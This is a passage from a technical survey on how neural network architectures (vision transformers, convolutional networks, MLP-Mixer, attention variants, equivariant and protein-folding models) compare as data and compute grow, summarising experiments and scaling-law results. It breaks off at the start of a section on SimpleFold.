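The small-data result was the first to be overturned. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained a model with the same architecture as ViT-Base on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, in 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Their model, DeiT, reached 81.8 per cent accuracy at 224 pixels and 83.1 at 384, compared with the 77.9 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had got from the same architecture and data.

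Most of the improvement came from heavier data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training pictures. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one picture into another, and other methods distort the picture or blank out part of it. Without Mixup and CutMix, the 224-pixel score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Augmentation also gives the network assumptions about images. When a distorted picture keeps its label, the network learns that the distortion doesn't matter, so this doesn't have to be built into the architecture.

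A convolutional network with almost as many parameters as DeiT, trained with the same data and augmentation, still scored 82.9 at 224 pixels, 1.1 points higher. To close that gap, Touvron and colleagues used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a trained teacher's predictions. They added one more token to the sequence and trained its output to match the label the teacher predicted.

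The choice of teacher mattered more than the teacher's accuracy.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT (transformer) | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| RegNetY-4GF (convolutional) | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| RegNetY-8GF (convolutional) | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF (convolutional) | 82.9 | 83.1 |

A convolutional teacher produced a better student than a more accurate transformer teacher did. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherited some of convolution's assumptions through the labels. The share of pictures on which the student and a convolutional network disagreed also fell, from 13.3 to 10.2 per cent. With the strongest teacher, longer training and 384-pixel pictures, the student reached 85.2 per cent accuracy. ViT-Base had reached only 84.15 per cent after pretraining on 303 million images, so for a model of this size a good teacher and a better recipe raised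 accuracy more than the extra data did.

The training recipe was fragile, though. When Touvron and colleagues left out either the random blanking of rectangles or stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, accuracy stayed below 5 per cent, although they note that other settings may have needed readjusting. With the plain optimiser common for convolutional networks, the model reached 74.5 per cent. As in translation, there is little sign that transformers are unusually easy to train.

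### Doing without attention

If weak assumptions and plentiful data are what matter, attention itself may be replaceable. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, tested this with a network that has neither attention nor convolution. It cuts the picture into patches as the ViT does and arranges their vectors in a table with one row per patch. Each layer then has two small feed-forward networks. One works along the rows, like the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. The other works down the columns and so mixes information between patches. For column i of the table X, the mixing step is

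$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\text{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i})$$

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple non-linear function. The same two matrices serve every column. In an attention layer, the weight that one patch gives another depends on what both of them show. In Mixer, the matrices are the same for every picture. They have a fixed size too, so the network needs larger matrices before it can read a larger picture. It needs no position encoding, because each patch has its own place in the column.

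Mixer did worse than the ViT when data were scarce, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. With large models and images 224 pixels wide, Mixer's accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 1.6 after 14 million, and 0.8 after about 300 million. The biggest Mixer reached 87.94 per cent at a higher resolution, between the BiT ResNet (87.54) and ViT-Huge (88.55). It took less than half as long to pretrain as ViT-Huge and processed 2.5 times as many images per second.

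Tolstikhin and colleagues also tested how much each design relied on the layout of pixels by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random way. This kept all the information but separated neighbouring pixels. Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45 per cent and a ResNet's by about 75 per cent. When they instead reordered whole patches and shuffled the pixels within every patch in the same way, Mixer was unaffected, but the ResNet still lost a lot of accuracy.

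Attention therefore gave at most a small advantage on images at large scale. Matching tokens by content lets a language model find a name mentioned earlier in the text, but it may matter less for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. Tolstikhin and colleagues left open whether Mixer would work on text, a question addressed in the comparison of ten architectures.

### Convolution with modern training

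In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues at Facebook and Berkeley (2022) asked how much of the transformer's advantage over the ResNet came from details that a convolutional network could adopt. They started with a 50-layer ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble Swin, a popular image transformer. The finished network used about as much computation per image as the smallest Swin. All the models in the table below were trained on ImageNet alone.

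| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1 |
| Longer training with the transformers' optimiser and augmentation | 78.8 |
| Layers redistributed, and the picture cut into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5 |
| A separate filter for each channel, in a wider network | 80.5 |
| Wider middle part in each block, and 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6 |
| Fewer non-linear functions, and fewer and different normalisation layers | 81.5 |
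| Separate layers for moving to a coarser grid | 82.0 |
| Swin, smallest version, for comparison | 81.3 |

The new training recipe alone added 2.7 points, almost half of the total gain. The remaining steps all came from transformers, although researchers had already tried each one in convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues called the result ConvNeXt.

Results on filter size are relevant to the idea that transformers do well because distant inputs can interact in one step. Widening the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised accuracy by 0.7 points, which made up for a loss from an earlier rearrangement. Filters of 9 × 9 or 11 × 11 brought no further gain, even in a larger network. For this task and at these sizes, a layer that connects the whole image seems to have little advantage over one that covers a small area, with depth and coarser grids connecting the more distant parts.

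Swin had already moved towards convolution. An image of 1,280 × 800 pixels, a typical size for object detection, contains 4,000 patches, so full attention scores 16 million pairs. Swin limits attention to small windows and uses coarser grids in later layers, which restores the locality and hierarchy of convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues therefore compared ConvNeXt mainly with Swin, but they also built a version that, like the ViT, keeps the same grid throughout. Using small filters instead of attention barely changed the scores. At three sizes, this version scored 79.7, 82.0 and 82.6 per cent, against 79.8, 81.8 and 82.6 for ViTs of similar size.

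These tests used 1.3 million images, few enough that convolution's assumptions ought to help. Liu and colleagues then pretrained on 14 million images. At matching sizes, ConvNeXt scored 87.5 per cent and Swin 87.3. A ConvNeXt with 350 million parameters reached 87.8, higher than any model in the 2020 comparison pretrained on the same collection. But 14 million images is still far fewer than the billions with which people most expected the transformer to win.

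### Equal compute on billions of images

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that many papers had compared image transformers with the original ResNet, and that the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute than any convolutional network. To run the comparison at that scale, they used an unmodified NFNet, a purely convolutional design from about the same time as the first ViT papers. They pretrained it on JFT-4B, a dataset of roughly 4 billion labelled images, in runs of 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

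The loss followed a power law in compute, as it does for language models. The best way to use more compute was to increase model size and the number of passes over the data at about the same rate, much as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for text.

After further training on ImageNet, the NFNet trained with the most compute matched the best transformers that used a similar amount. The transformers' scores come from earlier papers, which used a 3-billion-image version of the collection. Smith and colleagues converted the transformers' training compute to TPU-v4 hours by timing the original code.

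| Model | Design | Pretraining cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | about 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | about 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | about 280,000 | 90.45 |

An extra augmentation method in the final stage of training raised the NFNet's score to 90.4. Smith and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong evidence" that pretrained transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

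Training the BiT ResNet had taken about 240,000 core-hours on the previous generation of TPUs, whose cores have about half the theoretical speed. That is in the same range as the compute used for the NFNet, yet BiT reached only 87.5 per cent accuracy. The NFNet had a newer design, a better training recipe and over ten times as many training images. Much of the apparent limit of convolution in 2020 evidently came from that ResNet and its training.

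The study has weaknesses. NFNets were designed for TPU-v4 chips and run less well on others, so the hardware favoured convolution. All four models also score within 0.25 points of each other near 90 per cent, so close to the top of the test that differences between designs may be hard to see. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's on text, but Smith and colleagues measured how loss falls with compute only for the NFNets, and the four accuracies cannot show whether something similar holds for images.

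Transformers nevertheless took over much of computer vision, probably more for practical reasons than for accuracy. Smith and colleagues mention that the same components can handle several kinds of data, which is useful to a developer whose model reads both text and pictures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that large ViTs need much less memory than ResNets, so larger batches fit on a chip. Patches are also easy to hide, so a network can learn from unlabelled pictures by reconstructing missing patches, as a language model learns by predicting missing words. This approach became popular partly because it suits the ViT. These advantages grow as more people use the design.

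### Single pixels as tokens

ViT still assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, because it puts them in the same patch. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this last assumption of locality in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*. They made every pixel a token and learned the position vectors from scratch, so the network began with no information about which pixels were neighbours.

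| Assumption | Convolutional network | ViT | Pixels as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers use coarser grids | yes | no | no |
| Neighbouring pixels belong together | yes | yes, within patches | no |
| The same weights apply everywhere | yes | yes | yes |

Nguyen and colleagues compared single pixels with 2 × 2 patches as tokens on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels, in 100 classes. A small transformer scored 86.4 per cent with pixels and 83.7 with patches. On ImageNet pictures at reduced resolution, pixels scored higher at all three model sizes, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Pixels also gave better depth estimates from photographs and slightly better generated images, although the tokens for image generation came from a compressed version of the picture rather than raw pixels.

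Splitting each 2 × 2 patch into pixels gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many attention scores. More tokens usually help, so the gains do not prove that locality was holding the transformer back. It is safer to conclude that a transformer can learn which pixels are neighbours from 50,000 images without losing accuracy. That is surprising given how much data the ViT seemed to need in 2020, although these images were tiny and the training recipe was much better.

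Treating each pixel of a 224 × 224 image as a token produces 50,176 tokens, 256 times as many as with 16 × 16 patches, so full attention has to score 65,536 times as many pairs. Nguyen and colleagues present this as an investigation rather than a practical method, and describe patches as a useful shortcut that gives up some accuracy for speed. Their results also showed why small patches had seemed unhelpful before. If the number of tokens stays fixed, smaller patches require a smaller image. Shrinking the image to 14 × 14 pixels so that each pixel could be a token made accuracy much worse, because most of the information was lost.

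Sharing weights across positions seems to matter more to the transformer than locality. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues took an ordinary ViT with 16 × 16 patches and swapped pairs of pixels before dividing each image into patches, using the same swaps for every image. Swapping nearly all the pixels lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 82.8 to 57.6 per cent. Removing the position vectors instead lowered it by only about 1.5 points. After the swaps, each token holds 256 pixels from all over the image in an arrangement that no other token shares, so a matrix that detects an edge in one token is useless in the next. When each token is a single pixel, the same weights still work at every position.

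### A 7-billion-parameter image model

Image transformers have kept growing. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as ViT-Huge. It learned without labels from 1.689 billion images in public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of image models on ultrasound scans. In this kind of training, a student network learns to match a teacher network's outputs for the same picture. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had tried training without labels by hiding image patches, but their model scored 4 points lower than one trained with labels.

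Siméoni and colleagues then froze the parameters of the finished network and added task-specific parts on top. The resulting models set new records for finding objects in pictures and for labelling every region of a scene, beating systems adapted specially to those tasks. On tasks about the whole picture, such as naming its main subject, the model did about as well as the best models trained on images and captions.

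Adding parameters was not enough. In earlier models of this family with more than about 300 million parameters, the vectors for individual patches got worse during long training runs, even as the description of the whole picture improved. Siméoni and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the similarities between a picture's patches close to those computed by an earlier version of the network, which had cleaner patch vectors. They also replaced the learned positions used in 2020 with an encoding that treats the picture's rows and columns separately. This built some knowledge of the two-dimensional grid back into the largest model, even though it had more than enough data to learn it.

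DINOv3 shows that the transformer scales to 7 billion parameters on images, but it doesn't show that convolution would have failed, because nobody has trained a convolutional network of that size in the same way. Siméoni and colleagues used the big model as a teacher for smaller ones, including both ViTs and ConvNeXts. The ConvNeXts that *UltraBench 2* tested have 89 million and 198 million parameters. Convolution is still a reasonable choice for people with limited hardware.

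### Architectures compared with visual cortex

Accuracy on ImageNet is one way to see whether designs become more alike as they grow. Another is to measure how similar the networks are to brains. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) of EPFL compared over 600 image models with eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans looking at pictures. The macaque recordings came from electrodes in the brain, and the human recordings came from brain scans and sensors on or near the scalp. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's responses from the numbers inside the network. They scored the predictions on new pictures by their correlation with the real responses, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

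CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections modelled on the visual system, predicted the brain responses well after minimal pretraining, while ViTs clearly lagged. The gaps narrowed as data and compute increased, and at larger scales some ViTs overtook CORnet-S. The 2020 crossover followed the same pattern, but here none of the networks had been trained to predict brain responses.

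The convergence needs some care in interpretation, because the score levels off for every design. Gokce and colleagues fitted curves of the form

$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where S is the similarity score, X is the amount of data, compute or parameters, and E is the ceiling that the score approaches. More images raised the score further than more parameters did. Designs that all approach a ceiling will look alike near it, whether or not they would differ on a harder test. Better predictions at that point came mainly from the brain data. Recording responses to more pictures improved the fitted formula steadily, and further training of the networks on brain recordings gave moderate gains.

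## Ten architectures scaled side by side

Convolution kept up with the transformer on images once researchers trained both well, but most of those experiments compared only a few designs. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures on the same text with the same code. They built more than 100 models, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted text and then performed on 17 language tasks.

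### The designs and their slopes

The baseline was a standard transformer with an encoder and a decoder. Every model trained for 524,288 steps on English web text. The models learned by filling in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next word, because some of the designs cannot process a token without using the tokens after it. Each model then trained for another 100,000 steps on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. Most designs came in five sizes: tiny, small, base, large and XL. The baseline's five sizes had 16 million, 60 million, 223 million, 738 million and 2.9 billion parameters.

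For each design, Tay and colleagues plotted the loss against the compute for one pass through the network and fitted a straight line. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the slope shows how much the loss falls for each tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the corresponding slopes for task scores, which are on a different scale, so its numbers are comparable only with each other.

| Design | Difference from the plain transformer | Slope, loss | Slope, tasks |
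|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | applies the same layer parameters several times | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GLU variant | feed-forward part multiplies two versions of its input together | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Funnel Transformer | shortens the sequence on the way up the encoder | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Evolved Transformer | adds convolutions, chosen by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
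| Mixture of softmaxes | averages several softmaxes at the output | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Lightweight convolution | convolution in place of self-attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | fixed mixing of positions in the encoder | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | approximates attention at a cost linear in length | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | mixture of experts | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | shares one set of parameters across all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

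The plain transformer had the steepest slope on both measures. Designs that kept ordinary attention mostly had slopes of 0.43 to 0.50 for loss, and those that replaced or approximated it had slopes of 0.25 to 0.32. Tay and colleagues concluded that new built-in assumptions are risky at scale, and suggested this might be why most leading language models were still fairly plain transformers.

A power law is a curve on this kind of graph, so these slopes are not the exponents of a scaling law. The straight line also overstates how much large models gain from extra compute. Compute grew 5.6-fold between the base and XL transformers. If the line held, this would have lowered the loss by 0.40, but the loss fell by 0.26.

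### Rankings that change with size

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| GLU variant | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
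| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The table shows pretraining losses, so lower is better. Tiny models alone would have given little reason to prefer the transformer to lightweight convolution, since their losses differed by only 0.03. At XL the gap was 0.26. Performer was behind from the start and then nearly stopped improving. Its loss fell by 2.7 per cent from base to large, while the transformer's fell by 8.4 per cent.

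The Evolved Transformer changed rank most clearly as the models grew. On SuperGLUE it beat the plain transformer at the tiny size (57.1 to 56.9) and the small size (66.2 to 65.3), but it trailed 70.5 to 74.0 at the base size and stayed behind at larger sizes. Its early leads were small, though, and the plain transformer already did better on SQuAD at the tiny size.

Two variants beat the plain transformer. The mixture of softmaxes had a lower loss at every size, although its XL version took 1.8 times as much compute. The GLU variant had a lower loss at the first four sizes and tied at the fifth. Both still have lower slopes than the transformer, because a design that starts with a low loss has less room to improve. The slope measures how fast a design improves as it scales, but someone choosing a model at a given size would care more about the loss itself.

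### Good predictions and poor task scores

The XL MLP-Mixer and the large transformer both had a loss of 1.61, but the Mixer scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE and the transformer 78.3. Tay and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoder, which SuperGLUE tasks generally require to relate one part of the input to another, such as a question to a passage. Designs such as convolution, they argue, are not equipped for this. Mixer has a similar handicap because it mixes positions in a fixed way.

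Tolstikhin and colleagues designed Mixer for images and left open whether it would work on text. Tay and colleagues give a partial answer, because they used Mixer only in the encoder. Their result fits the suspicion that matching tokens by content matters more for text than for photographs.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Replacing attention's softmax with a function that scores each token separately raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent, but lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. A company that chose designs by loss alone could have missed the drop in accuracy.

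### How far to trust the slopes

Each slope is fitted to only a few points. A line through the five transformer losses in the table has a slope of 0.54, matching the published value, but a line through the four Performer losses has a slope of about 0.49, not the published 0.25. The published fits may include some of the extra configurations that Tay and colleagues trained. Because the slope depends heavily on which models are included, the flattening of Performer's losses from base to large is better evidence against it than its slope.

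The Switch Transformer shows the same problem. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest one badly, and its loss of 1.62 was worse than the 1.56 of the next size down. A line through the other four sizes has a slope of about 0.50, more than twice the published 0.23. The large Switch model also reached a lower loss than the large transformer while using two thirds of the compute. Wang, Chen and colleagues later found in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) that mixture-of-experts models, such as Switch, reach a lower test loss than ordinary ones for the same training compute. Developers of large models have since widely adopted the design, so its low slope would have been a poor reason to rule it out.

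All the models were trained with the same recipe and the same amount of text. The XL models should have had far more text than the tiny ones, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Tay and colleagues replied in the version published in 2023 that this probably mattered less in their study because they fine-tuned each model until it stopped improving. They also acknowledged that untried settings or tricks might make a design work at larger sizes.

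Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The GLU variant scored 74.5, 74.3 and 82.9 on SuperGLUE at the three largest sizes, although its loss fell steadily. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) had already found that many proposed changes to the transformer did not help in a shared setup. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 newer changes in the same way and trained the baseline three times to measure chance variation. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two changes clearly helped at 1.2 billion parameters. One of these failed to train at 3 billion, and the promising changes ranked differently at the two sizes.

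### Attention's assumptions or stable training

One reading of these results is that attention makes the right weak assumptions, and that designs which restrict or approximate it do worse as they grow. Tay argues more broadly in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* that the assumptions in a model and its training strongly affect how it scales.

Commentators such as Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, think the architecture matters much less. In Branwen's view, a design succeeds if signals and gradients pass through its layers without exploding or fading, and the differences between such designs disappear at fairly small scales. Deep stacks of fully connected layers, for instance, needed only normalisation to become competitive. Branwen thinks much better architectures exist, but that current ones are closely related to each other.

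Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a similar account in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He listed seven things that matter for progress, none of which was an architecture. The list included compute, the quantity and quality of data, and the length of training, and ended with normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers in the network stable.

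Tay and colleagues' experiment can't refute this position, because a design that scales badly may just need different settings. A better test would be to tune every design separately at every size, give each its best balance of parameters and data, and compare how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The well-tuned designs should differ by a constant factor in compute if stable training is all that matters, and by a growing factor if attention matters in itself.

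The existing evidence points in both directions:

- The widening gap between the LSTM and the transformer favours attention, because Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates for each design. They put the gap at a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute, whereas switching between two common optimisers, Adam and SGD, seemed to change compute needs only by a constant factor. Their models were small, though.
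- The convolutional networks that matched image transformers favour stable training, at least for photographs.
- Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, gave each design its own recipe and improved the transformer's exponent without touching attention. They normalised the running sum between groups of layers and added back the output of the first group. In ordinary transformers this sum grows with depth, so later layers change it less and less. A plain transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to match the modified one at 10²⁰ operations, and the advantage grew with scale. Increasing the depth during training raised the factor to 1.55.

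The result from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues suggests that signal flow can affect the exponent as well as the constant. If so, some of the poor slopes in 2022 may reflect difficulty training deep stacks of layers, and a steeper slope for the transformer would not by itself prove that attention was responsible.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the scaling exponents of current language models are fixed. In their theory, the loss falls with the one-third power of training time because of the softmax, and in inverse proportion to both width and depth. With the best balance of size and data, it therefore falls with the one-sixth power of compute. Details of the architecture and data change only the constants. This would support the stable-training explanation if it also held for networks without attention, but they fitted only transformers. They present the idea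 as a hypothesis that needs more checking.

No experiment has yet compared separately tuned models with and without attention on text at large scale. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) came close with 64 training runs on models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Modern linear-time models matched transformers on standard benchmarks but were worse at finding a fact in 500 tokens of context.

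### An artificial language that favours convolution

If a design's fit to its data determines how well it scales, there should be data on which the transformer scales worse than another design. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) constructed such data in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. They generated sequences from a random grammar in which one hidden symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and so on. After four rounds there are 16 visible tokens, and the network has to predict the last from the other 15.

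In one version, each round has 16 possible symbols and each symbol has four possible expansions. Since no two symbols share an expansion, each pair of tokens determines the hidden symbol above it. A network that finds the hidden symbols can therefore summarise distant parts of the sequence in a few variables, without training on every possible sequence.

The network has to discover the grouping from statistics. The four pairs that come from the same hidden symbol all have the same relationship to the final token, so a network can learn to treat them alike. But this relationship gets fainter with distance in the tree, and detecting a faint one takes more data. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the number of training sequences P needed to recover hidden symbols up to level ℓ as

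$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f} \;\text{(transformer)}, \qquad P_\ell \approx \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f} \;\text{(convolution)}$$

v is the number of symbols, m is the number of expansions per symbol, and f is the share of possible pairs that the grammar allows. With v = 16 and m = 4, the grammar allows 64 of the 256 pairs, so f is a quarter.

| Levels recovered | Sequences needed, transformer | Sequences needed, convolution |
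|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | about 22,000 | about 5,500 |
| 3 | about 350,000 | about 22,000 |

The convolutional network has an advantage because it applies the same filter to every pair. It learns the grouping from the nearest pair, where the signal is strongest, and the filter then works on all the others. It can find the next level by relating the final token to the hidden symbols it has already recovered, which give a stronger signal than raw tokens.

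Each further level cuts the remaining loss to a fraction f of its previous value. In this example, that takes 16 times as much data for the transformer and four times as much for the convolutional network. The loss above its floor is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data for the transformer, and to the amount of data itself for the convolutional network. In general, the convolutional network's exponent is twice the transformer's. The measured training curves agreed with the theory for several grammars.

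To find out which assumption was responsible, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a network with the same small filters but separate weights at each position. It matched the convolutional network for the first two drops in loss, then slowed to the transformer's rate, so weight sharing was essential to the convolutional network's advantage. A transformer also shares its matrices across positions, but it has to learn which tokens belong together. Sharing therefore probably helps this much only when the network's connections already group the right tokens.

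### From artificial grammars to real text

Cagnetta and colleagues tested convolution under ideal conditions. Their filters were two tokens wide and did not overlap, so each covered exactly one pair in the grammar, and the network had one layer for each level. Their transformer was simplified, with no feed-forward layers. Phrases in real sentences vary in length, so filters with fixed boundaries would cut through some of them. For example, the verb is farther from its subject in "the dog that chased the cat barked" than in "the dog barked". Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention's flexibility may help when the tree structure varies, or when a word's role depends on context outside its phrase.

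Related work makes the grammars more realistic. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives the rules at one level uneven frequencies, like those of real words. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) lets symbols expand into two or three others, so phrase boundaries vary from sentence to sentence.

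Even a realistic grammar may not give the same exponents as text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on sequences from simpler and simpler language models, ending with one that predicts each word from only the previous word. The scaling exponents changed steadily as the text got simpler, which also counts against Liu and Gore's claim that details of the data do not affect the exponents. On Tay and colleagues' web text, lightweight convolution improved more slowly than the transformer, the reverse of the ranking on the artificial grammar.

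Experiments on artificial data can still predict which changes will help on real text. Allen-Zhu used small synthetic tasks, with models under 100 million parameters, to develop an addition to the transformer that gives each token a weighted sum of itself and the three tokens before it. This is a short convolution, which builds in the assumption that nearby tokens matter. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, its benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the modified transformer matched the plain one's best score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, after about 30 per cent less training text. The saving was 25 to 32 per cent at all three model sizes trained on a trillion tokens, and it did not appear to shrink as the models grew. Two very large open mixture-of-experts models,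 Inkling and Marin, have since added short convolutions.

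## Protein folding and molecular forces

Convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which is only roughly true of photographs. Some assumptions from physics are exactly true. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so building this rule into a network won't limit its accuracy, however much data it trains on. If plain transformers still do well on molecules, it must be because they learn the rule easily from data, or because building it in makes a network slow or hard to train.

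### Turning a molecule

Equivariance is the property that turning the input turns the output in the same way. Suppose the force on one atom of a molecule is (1, 0, 0), which points along the x-axis. If someone turns the whole molecule by 90 degrees around the z-axis, the force becomes (0, 1, 0). It has the same strength and points the same way relative to the other atoms, but its coordinates are different. A network that predicts forces F and energy E from atomic positions x should therefore satisfy, for every rotation R,

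$$F(Rx) = R\,F(x), \qquad E(Rx) = E(x)$$

When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, but an ordinary network's output does not always rotate with its input. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) illustrates this with the step in a feed-forward network that sets negative numbers to zero. In two dimensions, this step leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating the vector by half a turn gives (−1, −1), which the step changes to (0, 0) when it should stay (−1, −1). The network therefore has to learn the same chemistry again for every orientation.

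One remedy is to allow only operations that respect rotation. A network can add two vectors, or multiply a vector by a number computed from lengths and angles, because rotating a molecule doesn't change those. Newton's second law has this form, since acceleration is the sum of the forces divided by the mass. More elaborate networks also use higher-order tensors, which are larger blocks of numbers that can describe directional shapes and have their own rules for rotating. A variant computes a standard orientation from the molecule, rotates the molecule to it, runs an ordinary network and rotates the answer back. It has trouble with nearly symmetrical molecules, where a tiny movement of one atom can flip the chosen orientation.

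The other remedy is to train an ordinary network on copies of each molecule in many random orientations, with the forces rotated to match. The network learns the rule only approximately, and the approximation may not hold for molecules unlike those in training. But designers can keep the standard layers. Equivariant layers usually run more slowly on GPUs, and Lippmann and Hamprecht cite several groups that found them hard to tune at scale.

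*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect built-in symmetry to help even with unlimited data. Training gradually narrows a set of possible functions. An ordinary network starts with almost all functions, while an equivariant one starts with only those that obey the symmetry, so it may need fewer steps to reach a good one. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued for the opposing view, the "bitter lesson", that building human knowledge into a system brings quick gains but holds back progress in the long run, because general methods benefit more from growing computing power.

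### What AlphaFold built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, and recent training sets contain only 160,000 to 180,000 experimental structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicted the shapes of single chains with about the same accuracy as experiments. Its designers built a lot of knowledge about proteins into it.

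- AlphaFold 2 read an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. If two residues tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch.
- It kept a vector of 128 numbers for every pair of residues, called the pair representation. A transformer also compares every pair of tokens, but it computes a fresh score for each pair in every layer. AlphaFold 2 carried what it had worked out about a pair from one layer to the next.
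- Its triangle updates made the pairs consistent with each other. If residues i and j are both 5 ångströms from residue k (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then i and j can be at most 10 ångströms apart.
- Its structure module, which placed the residues in space, used a rotation-aware form of attention called invariant point attention.

The triangle updates come in two kinds. Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, describe triangle multiplication, which updates the pair (i, j) with information about every third residue k. Without its gates and output matrix, the update is

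$$u_{ij} = \sum_k p_{ik} \odot q_{jk}$$

where p and q are learned projections of the vectors for the pairs (i, k) and (j, k), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Triangle attention instead lets the pair (i, j) attend to all pairs (i, k), and the third side, (j, k), raises or lowers each score. Both kinds consider every k for every pair, so their cost grows with the cube of the chain's length. A chain of 300 residues has 90,000 pairs and 27 million triples.

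AlphaFold 3 (2024) also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its designers replaced the structure module with a general-purpose transformer that generates atomic positions from random noise. According to a passage quoted by Lippmann and Hamprecht, the designers found that the architecture needed "no invariance or equivariance with respect to global rotations and translation", and left both out for simplicity. They kept the pair representation and the triangle updates.

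| Built in | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignments of related sequences | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pair representation and triangle updates | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rotation-aware structure module | yes | yes | no | no |

Meta's ESMFold replaces the alignments with a protein language model, a transformer trained on very many protein sequences. Apple's model, in the last column, has none of the three.

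### A folding model made of standard blocks

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, treated folding like image generation, with the amino-acid sequence in the role of the text prompt. In training, they mix the true atomic positions x with random noise ε:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$
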